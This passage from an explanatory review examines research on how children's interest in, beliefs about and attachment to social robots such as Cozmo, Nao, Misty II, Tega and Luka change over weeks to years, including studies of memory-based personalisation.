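| After 30 minutes of play | 3.42 | 3.63 | 2.71 |
| 2 weeks later | 3.43 | 3.66 | 2.61 |
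| 4 weeks later | 3.28 | 3.57 | 2.25 |
| 6 weeks later | 3.24 | 3.57 | 2.12 |
| 8 weeks later | 3.22 | 3.55 | 2.10 |

Both groups' scores rose by a little over half a point when they met Cozmo. The larger group kept 84% of that gain and finished at about 3.55 (3.10 + 0.53 × 0.84). The smaller group lost all of it and finished at about 2.10 (2.14 − 0.57 × 0.07), which is not statistically different from its starting score.

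Weighting the two groups' final scores by size gives an average of (266 × 3.55 + 76 × 2.10) ÷ 342, or about 3.23, which matches the measured 3.22 apart from rounding. But this average describes neither group well. Between the first play session and the last questionnaire, the larger group's score fell by about 0.08 and the smaller group's by about 0.61. The 76 children in the smaller group, 22% of the sample, account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in the average. Most children hardly changed their view of whether Cozmo has a mind, although the average alone suggests that children in general gradually stopped seeing one.

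Kühne and colleagues chose the number of groups partly by judgement. They tried dividing the children into one, two, three and four groups. A third group did not improve the fit significantly, and it made it harder to tell which child belonged where. A fourth did improve the fit, but one of the four groups contained only 16 children, and the researchers had decided to avoid very small groups. They preferred the two-group version, which also let them assign children to groups with the most confidence.

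Setting aside a group of 16 is sensible, because a group that small can easily be an accident of one sample. But a method designed to find the main patterns tends to exclude rare ones too. Sixteen children are just under 5% of 342, and a small minority who reacted unusually to a robot would form a group of about this size. Nothing suggests that these 16 were dependent on Cozmo.

The height of the early peak is also less certain than the levels at the end, because Cronbach's alpha for the four statements was only 0.57 after the first play session and 0.56 two weeks later, against 0.72 or more in the last three waves. Kühne and colleagues suggest that children were still deciding what Cozmo was early on. The method also assumes that every child in a group follows the same underlying line, so the 266 children certainly differed more than the table shows.

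About 78% of the children were in the group that kept seeing Cozmo as having something of a mind, yet fewer than 30% used it consistently. The two analyses cover slightly different samples, but roughly half of the children seem to have kept most of their new beliefs about Cozmo while playing with it irregularly or not at all.

### Which children belonged to which group?

Kühne and colleagues expected lonely children to be more likely to see a mind in a robot and to go on seeing it, which would be a warning sign. Studies of adults had found that loneliness makes people more inclined to anthropomorphise robots, and a child without friends might want the robot to be someone. Before Cozmo arrived, the researchers asked parents about their child's problems with other children, using statements such as "My child is rather solitary, tends to play alone".

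Peer problems did not predict which group a child belonged to. The estimate pointed slightly the other way but was far from statistically significant (p = 0.554). Age, sex, and a type of curiosity in which a child is bothered by not understanding something did not predict group either. The only predictor was how often children had seen real robots on television, on the internet, or in books and magazines. Each extra point on a five-point scale of this exposure multiplied the odds of belonging to the larger group by 1.72.

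The result on peer problems is only partly reassuring. The average score was 2.06 out of 5, so most of the children had few such problems, and a study of ordinary families may include hardly any badly isolated children. Kühne and colleagues also point out that a child who struggles with classmates may have warm relationships with parents and siblings. More importantly, the analysis tested whether peer problems predict anthropomorphism, but a lonely child could rely on a machine without believing it has feelings.

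CORDIS's *Future friends?*, a European Union summary of the wider project, similarly reports that children's attitudes to robots and the social norms around them mattered more for acceptance than personality characteristics such as anxiety. So the panel's findings give parents and teachers little help in predicting who will stay interested from a child's temperament or friendships.

### Five-year-olds who changed in opposite directions

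An average can also stay the same while individual children change. Van den Berghe, de Haas and colleagues (2021), in *A toy or a friend?*, studied 104 five-year-olds at nine Dutch primary schools. Each child had seven one-to-one English vocabulary lessons of about 17 minutes with a Nao robot called Robin. Before and after the lessons, an experimenter asked 12 yes-or-no questions about the robot, such as whether it could think, feel pain or be sad. Each child's score was the proportion of yes answers.

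That score was 0.60 before the lessons and 0.57 after them, which is not a statistically significant difference. But only 45 of the children kept roughly the same view, with scores that changed by at most one question. Another 35 saw Robin as less human than before, and 24 saw it as more human.

The answers to individual questions changed much more than the total, because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. The share of children who thought Robin could recognise them rose from 49% to 89%, while the share who thought it could be sad fell from 66% to 41% and the share who thought it could feel pain fell from 46% to 29%. These shifts make sense, because Robin greeted the children by name and referred to earlier lessons, but never expressed sadness or anger. When asked why Robin could or could not recognise them, children first said that it had not met them yet, and later said that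 it used their name every time.

Van den Berghe and colleagues suggest that expectations explain some of the differences between children. Over the same seven lessons, a child who expects a robot to chat could lose interest because it sticks to a script and doesn't answer questions, while a child who expects a machine could become more interested because it calls her by name.

Some of the movement must be noise, however. With only 12 questions, a five-year-old who answers two of them differently the second time counts as having changed. Extreme scores also tend to move back toward the middle on a second measurement, an effect called regression to the mean. Van den Berghe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but they reply that more scores fell than rose and that the individual answers changed in a meaningful pattern. This is a good argument that children's ideas about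 Robin really changed, but weaker evidence that the 24 whose scores rose were a distinct group.

In van den Berghe and colleagues' study, boys' scores fell from 0.60 to 0.53 while girls' stayed level, and younger children's scores fell more than older children's. The Cozmo panel found no such effects of age or sex. However, its children were all 8 or 9, so an age effect would be hard to detect, and they were playing with a toy at home instead of taking lessons from a humanoid at school. Two studies that disagree are not enough to conclude that boys tire of robots sooner. Van den Berghe and colleagues also excluded eight children who no longer wanted to take part, who may have been the ones who had lost the most interest in the robot.

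### Fewer readers, longer sessions

A small American study shows how differently children can behave with the same robot over four weeks. For *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement*, Cagiltay, White and colleagues (2022) lent 14 families a Misty II, a small semi-humanoid robot with an animated face, during the summer. The children were aged 10 to 12 and had little interest in science. They read popular-science books aloud to the robot, showing it printed tags on the pages so that it could comment on the passage. It also greeted them by name, recommended books and mentioned ones they had read together.

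The number of children who did not use the robot in a given week rose from none in the first week to one, two and finally four. The number who read with it at least a few times a week fell from 13 to seven. By these counts, interest faded much as it had with Cozmo.

The group used the robot less often over time, and by the end no child was using it every day. But the children who kept using it tended to read for longer at each sitting. In the first week, six children typically read for 15 minutes or more at a time. In the fourth week, nine of the ten still using the robot did. This doesn't necessarily mean they had grown fonder of it. The researchers had recommended sessions of 10 to 20 minutes, and a child may have got further into a good book.

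Cagiltay and colleagues used weekly interviews and the robot's logs to sort the children into four groups. Six adopted the robot and read with it regularly. Three changed how they used it, for instance by no longer reading aloud. Holidays or family visits interrupted another three for at least a week, and two stopped after the second week.

Each child had different reasons. One girl enjoyed the robot but stopped because she ran out of books that interested her. A boy who stopped still liked the books but read them alone, because reading aloud to the robot took longer. His parent said that reading with it had become "more of a chore". One girl who adopted the robot liked discussing a book with someone who "actually knows the book". Two of the children interrupted by holidays returned to the robot afterwards, and one of them called it a reading buddy that never had to rush off on an errand.

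The interviews also showed that usage logs can be misleading. One boy's log recorded daily reading, but he had stopped reading aloud and no longer showed the robot the tags, so it had little to respond to. Another read about once a week, mostly on the day the researchers called. Three children said the payment at the end was part of their motivation. With only 14 families, the sizes of the four groups mean very little, but the study makes it seem unlikely that all children naturally tire of a robot at the same rate.

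### What a falling average can hide

None of these studies measured dependence, such as whether a child found it hard to stop using the robot or turned less to other people. The Cozmo panel recorded use, acceptance, companionship and beliefs about the robot. Van den Berghe and colleagues asked what kind of thing the children thought the robot was, and Cagiltay and colleagues followed reading habits.

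Two papers on a home robot offer somewhat more relevant evidence. They appear to describe the same trial, in which some families of autistic children kept the robot and others gave it back. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) reports that guardians still described the robot as a much-liked part of the home routine, and that anxiety fell among the children who kept it. But *Beyond Usability* (2026) reports that these children ended with lower parent-rated social motivation than those who gave it back (30.21 versus 37.22), although the two groups had started at similar levels. One mother said that when guests came, her son went off to play with the robot instead of greeting them.

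This looks like displacement. There is less sign that children found it hard to stop using the robot. One guardian said that a child who lost the robot asked for it a few times and adapted after about a week. The parents knew whether they still had the robot, which could have affected their ratings, and those without it may have played with their children more. The results may also not apply to children who are not autistic. Still, the trial suggests that a robot can remain popular and calm a child while the child seeks out other people less.

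A fall in average use can hide a rise among a few children. Suppose that 100 children each use a robot for 30 minutes a day in the first week. Two months later, 95 of them use it for 5 minutes a day and the other five use it for 120. The average is now (95 × 5 + 5 × 120) ÷ 100, or 10.75 minutes. A researcher could accurately report that average use had fallen by nearly two-thirds, even though five children had quadrupled their use and now accounted for more than half of all the minutes.

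Those five children would be hard to spot in many studies. If 5% of children react this way, a study with 14 children has about an even chance of including none of them. A class of 37, the size of the one that hosted Robovie for two months, would probably include one or two, and they might pass for enthusiasts, like the girl who talked to Robovie in every break. A panel of 342 would include about 17, which is enough to study if the researchers looked for a group that small.

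The example does not show that such children exist, and two hours a day would not by itself make a child dependent. Neither of the two main groups in the Cozmo panel kept attributing more and more of a mind to the robot over the weeks. But the average can fall even when a minority of children are dependent, and these studies did not include the questions that would reveal that dependence.

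## Why does interest fade, and does a robot that remembers the child hold it longer?

Whether children would tire of an LLM companion as they tired of Robovie or Cozmo depends on why they tired of the robots. If they got bored because the robots ran out of things to say, an LLM companion that can say far more might keep their interest. A better machine would make less difference if the children would simply rather play outside.

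Researchers have suggested at least five reasons why interest fades. Several could apply in the same classroom, but they differ in when they would lower interest and what would raise it again.

| Possible cause | When interest should fall | What should prevent or reverse the fall |
|---|---|---|
| The child expected more than the robot can do | Early, and most among children with the highest hopes | A realistic introduction |
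| The repertoire runs out | When the robot starts to repeat itself | New material |
| The robot fails to understand speech | After failed exchanges, whatever the topic | Reliable recognition |
| Other activities compete | When something better is available | Fewer alternatives |
| The child learns how the machine behaves | Gradually, as its actions become easier to predict | Surprises that look deliberate |

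More children visited Robovie on rainy days, and other toys drew children away from Cozmo, so competing activities matter. Toddlers lost interest in QRIO while it repeated one song and regained it afterwards, which fits two explanations equally well. Children may lose interest when a robot runs out of new things to do, or they may lose interest as they learn how it works, since a robot that repeats itself is also easy to predict.

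### Learning to predict the machine

In *The Dynamics of Anthropomorphism in Robotics*, Lemaignan, Fink and Dillenbourg turn that idea into a three-phase model. Initialisation lasts from a few seconds to a couple of hours. People arrive with some readiness to see the robot as humanlike, which depends on their personality, the robot's design and the situation, and the novelty of first contact raises anthropomorphism to a peak. During familiarisation, which takes up to several days, they learn to predict the robot's behaviour. What looked complex starts to look simple, and they increasingly treat the robot as a tool. During stabilisation, anthropomorphism settles at a lasting level, which can be zero or much higher.

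In the model, surprising behaviour can also make anthropomorphism rise again for a while. If a robot that always takes the same route suddenly takes another, someone watching may suppose it had a reason. If the detour looks like a fault, anthropomorphism may fall instead. Because the effect depends on whether the behaviour seems intentional, a bug that looks deliberate can make a robot seem cleverer.

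Lemaignan, Fink and colleagues add in *The Cognitive Correlates of Anthropomorphism* that how much people anthropomorphise a robot at first is generally unrelated to how much they do so in the long term. Two people may be equally taken with a humanoid at first, but one may form a lasting bond with it while the other is disappointed and ends up treating it as an appliance. Some owners keep anthropomorphising robots that look nothing like people, such as Roomba vacuum cleaners. A humanlike design can raise hopes so high that people stop using the robot.

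The model rests on a literature review, a field study of vacuum cleaners in homes and two experiments with children that were still under way. Lemaignan and colleagues call it preliminary and describe the psychological part as speculative. The later Cozmo panel fits the model's general shape, with an early peak and lasting levels that differed between children. The timing fits less well, because the average hardly moved in the first two weeks. Lemaignan and colleagues also expect people who know technology well to end up seeing a robot as a tool, because they can predict it better, but children who had seen more robots in the media were more likely to keep seeing a mind in Cozmo. This is only mild evidence against the model, because watching robots on television is not the same as understanding them.

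A larger problem is that the model describes anthropomorphism, and a child can stop seeing a mind in a robot without losing interest in it. In an experiment with 168 children aged 7 to 10, van Straten, Peter and Kühne told some of them that a person was controlling Nao. Those children saw the robot as less autonomous and less humanlike, but they felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much. When van Straten and colleagues had earlier explained to children that Nao has no human psychology, the children also felt just as close to it, but they trusted it less. In another experiment, children aged 8 to 10 did feel less close to the robot when it told them itself that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. *You're Doing It Wrong! Studying Unexpected Behaviors in Child-Robot Interaction* found that children aged 4 and 5 who anthropomorphised the robot more showed less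 engagement in their behaviour.

These experiments were short, and hearing an explanation once may affect a child differently from discovering a robot's limits over weeks. The experiments also differ in their results on closeness. On balance, they suggest that growing understanding better explains why children stop seeing a mind in a robot than why they stop playing with it.

### Do children tire of the robot or of the lesson?

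Most school trials have no group that does the same activity without a robot, so children could be losing interest in either the robot or the activity. *Engagement in longitudinal child-robot language learning interactions* (de Haas, Vogt and colleagues, 2022) includes such a group. De Haas and colleagues analysed the English lessons in which van den Berghe and colleagues had asked five-year-olds about the robot Robin. The researchers assigned 54 children to each of three versions of the lessons. One had a robot that acted out the meaning of new words, another had a robot that only pointed, and the third had just a tablet that played the robot's voice.

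Raters watched two short clips from each of the seven sessions and scored from 1 to 5 how absorbed the child was in the task. All three groups started at about 4.0. By the sixth session, the average was 3.03 with the gesturing robot, 3.23 with the pointing robot and 3.16 with the tablet alone, so interest fell about as much without a robot as with one. The lessons introduced new words in new settings each time, such as a zoo, a bakery and a playground, but all followed a similar script.

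Scores recovered to between 3.41 and 3.68 in the seventh session, when the children filled a photo book with pictures of words they already knew. The new format may have revived their interest, or they may have enjoyed recognising the words. The robot also told them that this was their last time together, and Robovie had also drawn a bigger crowd once the class knew it was leaving.

Missing recordings weaken the comparison. De Haas and colleagues had usable video for 73% of the sessions, and the degrees of freedom in their main test imply that only 26 children had a complete set. A test that small could easily miss a modest advantage for the robot. The raters also scored engagement with the robot itself, which was somewhat higher when the robot used gestures (3.39 against 3.11). Engagement with the robot did not change significantly over the seven sessions, but that test included only about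 15 children.

In one earlier trial that de Haas and colleagues review, children aged 6 to 10 practised science with an autonomous robot for four months. Their interest in the lessons dropped, then rose when the robot moved on to new material. In another, children's engagement held steady over five chess games in five weeks. Chess may have helped, since each game is different even if the robot behaves much the same.

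The lessons provide little evidence about whether speech-recognition failures put children off. The software could not reliably detect children's speech, so an experimenter prevented such failures by pressing a button whenever a child had repeated a word. Parreira, Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Calling for Backup*, describe children's responses to repeated robot errors as largely unexplored. Young children may overlook some mistakes. The four- and five-year-olds in *You're Doing It Wrong!* noticed few of a robot's misbehaviours during a domino game and stayed engaged.

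### A robot that stored the children's answers

Two Dutch experiments tested whether memory-based personalisation gives children a reason to keep interacting with a robot after the novelty fades. *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, 2022) drew on the two-month Robovie trial, in which children who felt they could be friends with the robot kept interacting with it, while those who saw it as more of a machine lost interest. This does not show that friendship kept the children coming, because children may call a robot a friend because they enjoy it. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which children get the friendlier robot.

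The 46 children, nearly all aged 8 to 10, each had five conversations of about 15 minutes with a robot called Hero over two months. Three professional writers prepared the material. Hero told a continuing story about competing in the Robot Olympics, and between episodes it chatted about subjects such as food and animals. Of the children, 24 talked to a version with memory and 22 to a version without it.

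The memory worked in a few steps:

1. Hero asked a question with a short answer, such as which wild animal the child would like as a pet.
2. Google's speech recognition turned the answer into text, and the program picked out the relevant word and stored it.
3. The writers had left gaps in Hero's later lines, which the program filled with stored words. If a child had chosen a sheep and the colour purple, Hero could ask whether it would be cool to have a purple sheep.
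4. The program also used stored answers to choose topics and continue the story. A child who had agreed to coach Hero for the Olympics was still its coach the following week.

Hero also used the child's name, and each child invented a secret handshake to start and end every meeting. Without memory, Hero waved, used no names, chose topics at random and filled the same gaps with generic words. From the second session on, a memory feature appeared about once a minute.

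After each session, the children rated their willingness to continue. In the group whose robot did not remember them, the median fell from 4.6 out of 5 in the first two sessions to 4.3 in the fifth. In the group whose robot did, the median was 4.8 in each of the last two sessions and did not change significantly over the study. The gap between the groups in the fifth session was large, at 0.85 standard deviations.

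Ligthart and colleagues conclude that a robot that remembers children keeps them interested for longer. Their evidence is suggestive, but the interaction test, which directly compares how interest changed with and without memory, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07, against 0.05). A significant fall in only one group is weaker evidence, because two fairly similar falls can land on either side of the threshold. The analysis may have understated the effect, since it left out two children whose robot didn't remember them and who had quit after three sessions to concentrate on their schoolwork.

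The result for closeness is stronger, although memory only slowed the decline. Scores stayed roughly level from the first session to the third and then fell in both groups, ending at 3.95 out of 5 for children whose robot remembered them and 3.41 for the others. The interaction test was significant (p < 0.0005). The two groups were almost equal after the third session. The memory group then dropped by at least half a point, so the other group must have dropped by about a point or more.

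Children did not disclose more about themselves to the robot that remembered them. The researchers measured this by counting the words in children's answers to three follow-up questions per session, such as why chilli pepper was their favourite pizza topping. Such questions are unlikely to draw out anything private, so the result doesn't show whether a machine's memory encourages children to confide in it.

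Children whose robot had a memory also smiled more. At the handshake, a dance move set to music, 44% of them smiled, compared with 14% of the children who got a wave, but the handshake is funnier than a wave whether or not the robot remembers it. Personal references are better evidence that memory matters, because 36% smiled when Hero mentioned something they had told it and 6% smiled at a generic remark. Since the children received all the memory features together, the experiment can't show which feature affected closeness.

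This study gives little support to two of the other proposed causes. Children answered 82% of Hero's 2,094 questions by speech alone and nearly all the rest by pressing a button on the robot's foot, so failed speech recognition is unlikely to explain much of the decline. Willingness also fell in the group without memory even though every session had a new episode and new topics. The new material may have kept that decline small, however, since median willingness was still high at 4.3.

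### Nine months apart

*Back to School* (Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar memory on a Nao robot that taught maths. The robot put multiplication problems into stories about its former jobs, such as a dishwashing shift with 7 stacks of 14 plates. Children had three sessions within a week, and 113 of them had a fourth session nine months later.

At that reunion, Nao greeted the children in the memory group with their name and secret handshake, then recalled five of their interests or preferences. It waved to the other children, told them it was nice to see them again and reintroduced itself. A six-item questionnaire, scored from 1 to 4, measured what the researchers call relationship formation, which combines comfort, similarity, friendship and willingness to continue.

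Both groups had a median score of 3.8 after the third session. After the fourth, the median fell to 3.6 in the group without memory and stayed at 3.8 in the group with it, although scores in the memory group also fell slightly overall (p = 0.035). The difference between the groups after the reunion was small and only just significant (p = 0.048). The scores moved in the direction Ligthart and colleagues had predicted, but the interaction test was not significant (p = 0.19), so the study does not establish that memory slowed the decline.

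In their answers to individual questions after the reunion, children who noticed more references to things they had told the robot were a little more likely to call it a friend (a correlation of 0.23) and to feel that it suited them (0.34). But they were not significantly keener to go on chatting with it (0.10) or to meet it more often (−0.03). Children who were more interested in the maths stories tended to want both (0.40 and 0.34). Being remembered may therefore contribute more to closeness than to engagement, which may depend more on good material. That would explain how a child could feel close to a robot but have little wish to use it. It is only a possibility, because the correlations are modest and the earlier experiment did find greater willingness among children whose robot remembered them.

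Some children in the group without memory still felt that the robot remembered them. The researchers analysed interviews with 26 children from this group, and about a fifth wrongly thought that Nao had recalled their name, interests or handshake. Another 38% felt remembered but could not explain why. For some, it was enough that Nao said it was nice to see them again. These impressions would make the two groups more alike and could hide part of memory's effect.

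What a robot remembers about a child can also become outdated. In the first week, children found the maths stories more interesting when Nao fitted them to the children's tastes. Nine months later, when about 60% of the stories drew on answers from the first week, this advantage had disappeared. A ten-year-old may no longer care about the animal she named at nine, or may never have cared much about it and named it only because the robot asked.

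Both experiments mainly involved children aged 8 or older. Ligthart and colleagues cite earlier work in which children aged 7 to 10 responded more positively to a robot with memory, while those aged 4 to 6 responded more positively to one without it. The results of the two experiments may therefore not hold for a toy that talks to preschoolers.

### Did the children feel less close, or answer differently?

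Ligthart and colleagues doubt that falling closeness scores mean a worsening relationship. A child who has just met a robot has no relationship to rate, so the first score may describe what the child hopes for. After several meetings, the child can rate the relationship itself. The score would then fall because it reflects experience instead of hope, even if the child never felt less close.

The 2024 study supports this in two ways. Cronbach's alpha for the relationship questionnaire rose from 0.73 to 0.85 between the two measurements, which Ligthart and colleagues take as a sign that the children had become surer of what they were rating. They also point out that scores fell after a similar number of sessions in both experiments, although only one included a nine-month break. If absence had weakened the relationship, the break should have made a difference. However, the two experiments used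 different questionnaires and activities, so the comparison is rough.

The rise in alpha could also occur alongside a real loss of interest. When almost every child gives the top answer, there is little shared variation between questions, and alpha tends to be low. Alpha can rise as scores fall and spread out, whatever the reason for the fall. The children were also nine months older, which may have made their answers more consistent.

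Another difficulty is that the children's ratings of closeness to Hero held steady until the third session. By then, they had talked with it for about 45 minutes, long enough to discover some of its limits, so if experience was replacing hope, the ratings should already have started to fall. On the other hand, neither the length of their answers nor the warmth of their reactions to Hero fell reliably between sessions, which is what we would expect if their feelings had stayed the same while their use of the scale changed. Both measures are rough, so the question remains open.

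Researchers could separate the two accounts by asking children at the end to rate the first meeting again. Children whose standards had changed would give that meeting a low score too, while those who had grown less close would remember feeling closer then. Memory over two months is imperfect, so it would also help to ask at every session how close the child feels to the robot now and how close the child thinks they could become. If hopes were fading while closeness held, only the answer about the future should fall.

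A useful check would be to let each child choose, from the first session on, between another conversation with the robot and something else they enjoy. If children chose the robot less often as their closeness scores fell, and the alternatives stayed the same, the falling scores would more likely reflect a cooling relationship than a correction of early hopes. More sessions would also help, because a correction should level off once the child knows the robot, while a cooling relationship could keep declining.

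If early scores mostly reflect children's hopes, single-session studies overstate how close children feel to robots, and a drop in scores over the following months is poor evidence that bonds weaken with time.

### Personalisation that improved learning

Robots can also adapt to a child without remembering anything personal the child has said. Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017), in *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study*, put a Nao robot and a touchscreen in each of two British classrooms for two weeks, with no researcher present during lessons. The 59 children, aged 7 and 8, took turns sorting pictures with the robot in five-minute sessions. In one class, the robot used the children's names, spoke in a friendlier way, adjusted its speed and accuracy to theirs and repeated material they had found hard. In the other class, the robot behaved the same way with every child.

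The personalised robot's class learned more about the Stone Age, which was new to them, but not about times tables, which they already knew. The Stone Age result depends partly on how learning was measured. The average test score rose from 73% to 81% in the personalised class and from 76% to 80% in the other. Baxter and colleagues calculated a learning score by dividing each child's change in marks by the number of marks the child could still gain. On a 24-point test, a child who drops from 22 to 20 gets −1, while one who climbs from 12 to 14 gets only 0.17. A few strong pupils who lose marks can therefore pull down a class's average learning score, and the class without personalisation ended up with a negative one although its average mark had risen.

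Personalisation made no significant difference to how much the children enjoyed the activity, how socially present the robot seemed or how much support they felt it gave. After their second and third turns, the children were also asked whether they would next like to play with the robot, classmates, a book or a games console, or play outside. The share choosing the robot fell by about 3 percentage points in the personalised class and 14 in the other, but neither change was significant. Each child had only three or four turns on average, and with one class per version, differences between the classes or their teachers could have affected the results.

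Baxter and colleagues found evidence that a robot can teach better when it adapts to a child, but they did not measure attachment, so their experiment is not evidence that children become attached to such robots.

### Which causes could a better machine remove?

A small repertoire is the clearest technical limit. Ligthart and colleagues needed three professional writers to fill 75 minutes of conversation per child, and they describe creating enough good material as the main challenge. An LLM largely removes that work because it generates its own conversation. Engineers can also fix unreliable speech recognition, or avoid it with something as simple as a button.

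Unlimited material may not hold a child's interest if it always comes in the same form. The language lessons introduced new words and places each time, but the children's attention dropped with or without the robot. A more flexible machine could change the activity as well as the topic, as the photo-book session did, but no trial here shows how long that would keep children interested.

Better technology can only partly solve the problem of disappointed expectations. Improving the robot brings it closer to what the child hoped for, but making it more humanlike may also raise those hopes. Adults can also keep expectations realistic by being honest about what the robot is, and this need not spoil the friendship. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Children and robots future friends* (2021), van Straten's thesis found that children may see robots as potential friends regardless of what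 they know about the robots' limitations, although this honesty can somewhat change how children relate to them.

A child will also learn how a better machine behaves, though probably more slowly because its behavior is more varied. Once that behavior is familiar, the child might find it dull or comforting. The three-phase model allows for both outcomes but gives no way to predict which a particular child will experience.

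Engineers can do less about competing activities than about any other cause of fading interest. A better machine may draw more of a child's time away from other toys, but its designers do not decide whether the child has friends to play with or somewhere to go after school. Such alternatives give children reasons to leave even an excellent machine, but they would do little to limit use by a child who has few of them, however good or bad the machine was.

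## Do children stay attached to a robot they have stopped using?

A child can stop playing with a robot and still care about it. The Dutch children who met their maths robot again after nine months, for example, still rated the relationship near the top of the scale. If affection often outlasts use, a drop in use is weak evidence that a bond has ended.

However, a child can care about a robot without being attached to it in the strict sense. The child may be fond of the robot, meaning that they like it and want to keep it, or may be sad when it leaves but cheerful again within days. Attachment also requires turning to the robot for comfort.

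### Closeness over two months of storytelling

In the Boston study by Kory Westlund and colleagues, children took turns telling stories with Tega, a soft red-and-blue robot that worked without a human operator. Tega told a story, asked the child to retell it, used the child's name and occasionally mentioned stories they had shared. On the circle task, where 7 is the closest, the children gave these average ratings:

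| Figure | After the first session | After the last session |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 4.55 | 5.10 |
| Parent | 4.84 | 5.24 |
| Best friend | 4.82 | 5.03 |
| Pet or favourite toy | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Bad guy from the movies | 1.81 | 1.77 |

Children's ratings of their closeness to the robot did not fall over the two months. They rose by 0.55 points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). Ratings for parents, best friends and pets also rose, by an average of 0.31 points. Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that the children may have understood the circles better the second time.

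The children also told Tega slightly more about themselves by the last session. In the second and last sessions, the robot talked about its own abilities, saying for instance that it was bad at singing, and asked about the child's. The average number of things a child disclosed rose significantly, from 1.11 to 1.57. Most were skills, such as riding a bike, rather than anything very private.

Over the same period, the children became less sure that Tega really liked them. Their average answer fell from 1.76 to 1.37 on a scale from 0 for no to 2 for yes. But they felt no less close to the robot. This agrees with the experiments in which van Straten and colleagues told children the truth about Nao without reducing their closeness to it.

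In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) looked for signs of a bond in the way children talked. At two Boston-area preschools, 17 children aged 4 to 6 had eight sessions of 10 to 15 minutes over ten weeks with Green, a furry robot that a person controlled remotely. The child and the robot took turns telling stories. From the fifth session on, Green told 12 of the children stories that suited their language ability, while the other five heard stories that were too easy or too hard.

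Kory-Westlund and Breazeal measured rapport by how closely a child's use of small grammatical words, such as "and" or "the", matched the robot's. Among adults, closer matching goes with a closer relationship. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average match rose from 0.66 to 0.71 among children whose stories suited them and fell from 0.74 to 0.71 among the others. The difference between these changes was not significant. Children who matched the robot closely in the first four sessions usually still did in the last four (a correlation of 0.80).

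Children with more rapport also used more of Green's phrases in their own stories, with a correlation of 0.67 in the first half of the study and 0.73 in the second. But both measures capture how much a child talks like the robot, so part of the correlation may come from that overlap.

The children learned new words from the stories, and their average score on a 24-word test rose from 13.4 to 18.9. Rapport was not significantly related to these scores. Children who borrowed more phrases tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.51), but the result missed the strict threshold that Kory-Westlund and Breazeal used because they had run many tests. In an account for the MIT Media Lab, Kory-Westlund reports similar correlations between vocabulary, copying and measures of the relationship in other data. Such correlations can't show whether feeling close to a robot helps a child learn, since a child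 with good language skills may do well on all these measures.

In both studies, the children were still meeting the robot every week or so. Closeness can therefore last for two months with light contact, but researchers need later follow-ups to learn whether it lasts once a child has largely stopped using the robot.

### A reading robot four years later

Zhao and McEwen (2025) describe such a return visit in *The robot that stayed*. They first studied 20 Toronto-area families over six months in 2021, when the children were 3 to 6 years old. The study used Luka, a 24-centimetre tabletop robot that recognises picture books and reads them aloud. In spring 2025, when the children were 7 to 10, the researchers interviewed 19 of the families for 60 to 90 minutes each; the other family had moved abroad.

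Eighteen of the 19 families still had the robot. They said they used it much less after the first year and only a little by the third and fourth. Ten still turned it on now and then for stories or entertainment, sometimes for a younger sibling. Most kept it on view, often on a shelf or desk, and some charged it regularly even though they rarely used it.

Eight children described Luka as like a friend or part of the family. Lucas (a pseudonym), aged nine, said Luka was "kind of like my little brother" and that he would be sad if it were gone, although he knew it was a robot. Ten children speculated, usually with a sheepish laugh, that Luka had feelings or got lonely when it was off. Mira kept it on a shelf with storybooks and special toys that she no longer played with all the time, and said she liked "knowing they're there".

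The robot seemed to matter more than that to a few children. Eight-year-old Ella, who was anxious about the dark, would take it to her room to hear a story or soft music, and her mother said it made Ella feel that someone was there. When nine-year-old Ethan's family let the battery run down completely, he cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" and was relieved when the robot restarted. Another child teared up during the interview while remembering how much they used to love the robot.

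Parents had their own reasons for keeping Luka. One father said he was as attached to it as the children were and had argued against giving it away. Another parent said throwing it out would feel wrong, like throwing away a gift. Eleven families stressed its value as a reminder of the child's early years or of learning to read. Parents largely decide what stays in a home, so the 18 families' decision to keep the robot is weak evidence of how the children felt.

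Zhao and McEwen caution that the families were probably more motivated and keener on technology than most. All had bought Luka themselves and agreed to join a study of it. Nearly all of them also took part in the follow-up, so the main selection happened in 2021. The study also didn't compare Luka with other possessions. Families may be just as likely to keep a wooden train set for four years, in which case keeping the robot wouldn't indicate a special attachment to it.

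The interviews were also likely to prompt nostalgia. Interviewers asked what the robot represented and whether the family felt attached to it, and had children draw themselves using it at age 5 and at their current age. The study has no usage logs from the intervening years to check these memories against. It is good evidence that many of these children still liked having Luka around, but weaker evidence of how their feelings had changed since 2021.

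The one girl whose family gave Luka away had stopped using it after starting first grade. When the family moved to a smaller apartment, she agreed to let a younger cousin have it. Her mother thought she had always seen it as more of a tool than a friend. However, the paper also describes the family displaying the robot under a nameplate the girl had made, so the details, and any contrast with the other families, are uncertain.

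Most of these children seem to have stayed fond of the robot after they stopped using it, without finding it hard to give up. A girl who is content to know that Luka is on her shelf isn't dependent on it. Zhao and McEwen had prepared for children to become distressed at the thought of parting with the robot, and saw no acute distress. But the children had cut back gradually and could still turn Luka on whenever they liked, so losing it abruptly would be a harder test of dependence.

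### Sympathy for a robot in a closet

When Ethan cried that his family had killed Luka, he may have been upset at losing the robot or felt guilty about what had happened to it. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) found in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* that children can feel sorry for a robot they barely know.

Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, came to a laboratory at the University of Washington. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a robot that a researcher controlled remotely. Robovie talked about coral, played I Spy and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. Then an experimenter interrupted the game during Robovie's turn and told it to go into the closet. Robovie said that this was unfair and hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of being alone in the dark, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

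Very few children said anything during this scene, but they had plenty to say in the 50-minute interview that followed:

| Percentage of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 |
| Robovie can be their friend | 83 | 87 | 60 |
| They might go to Robovie for comfort if sad | 53 | 60 | 52 |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 |
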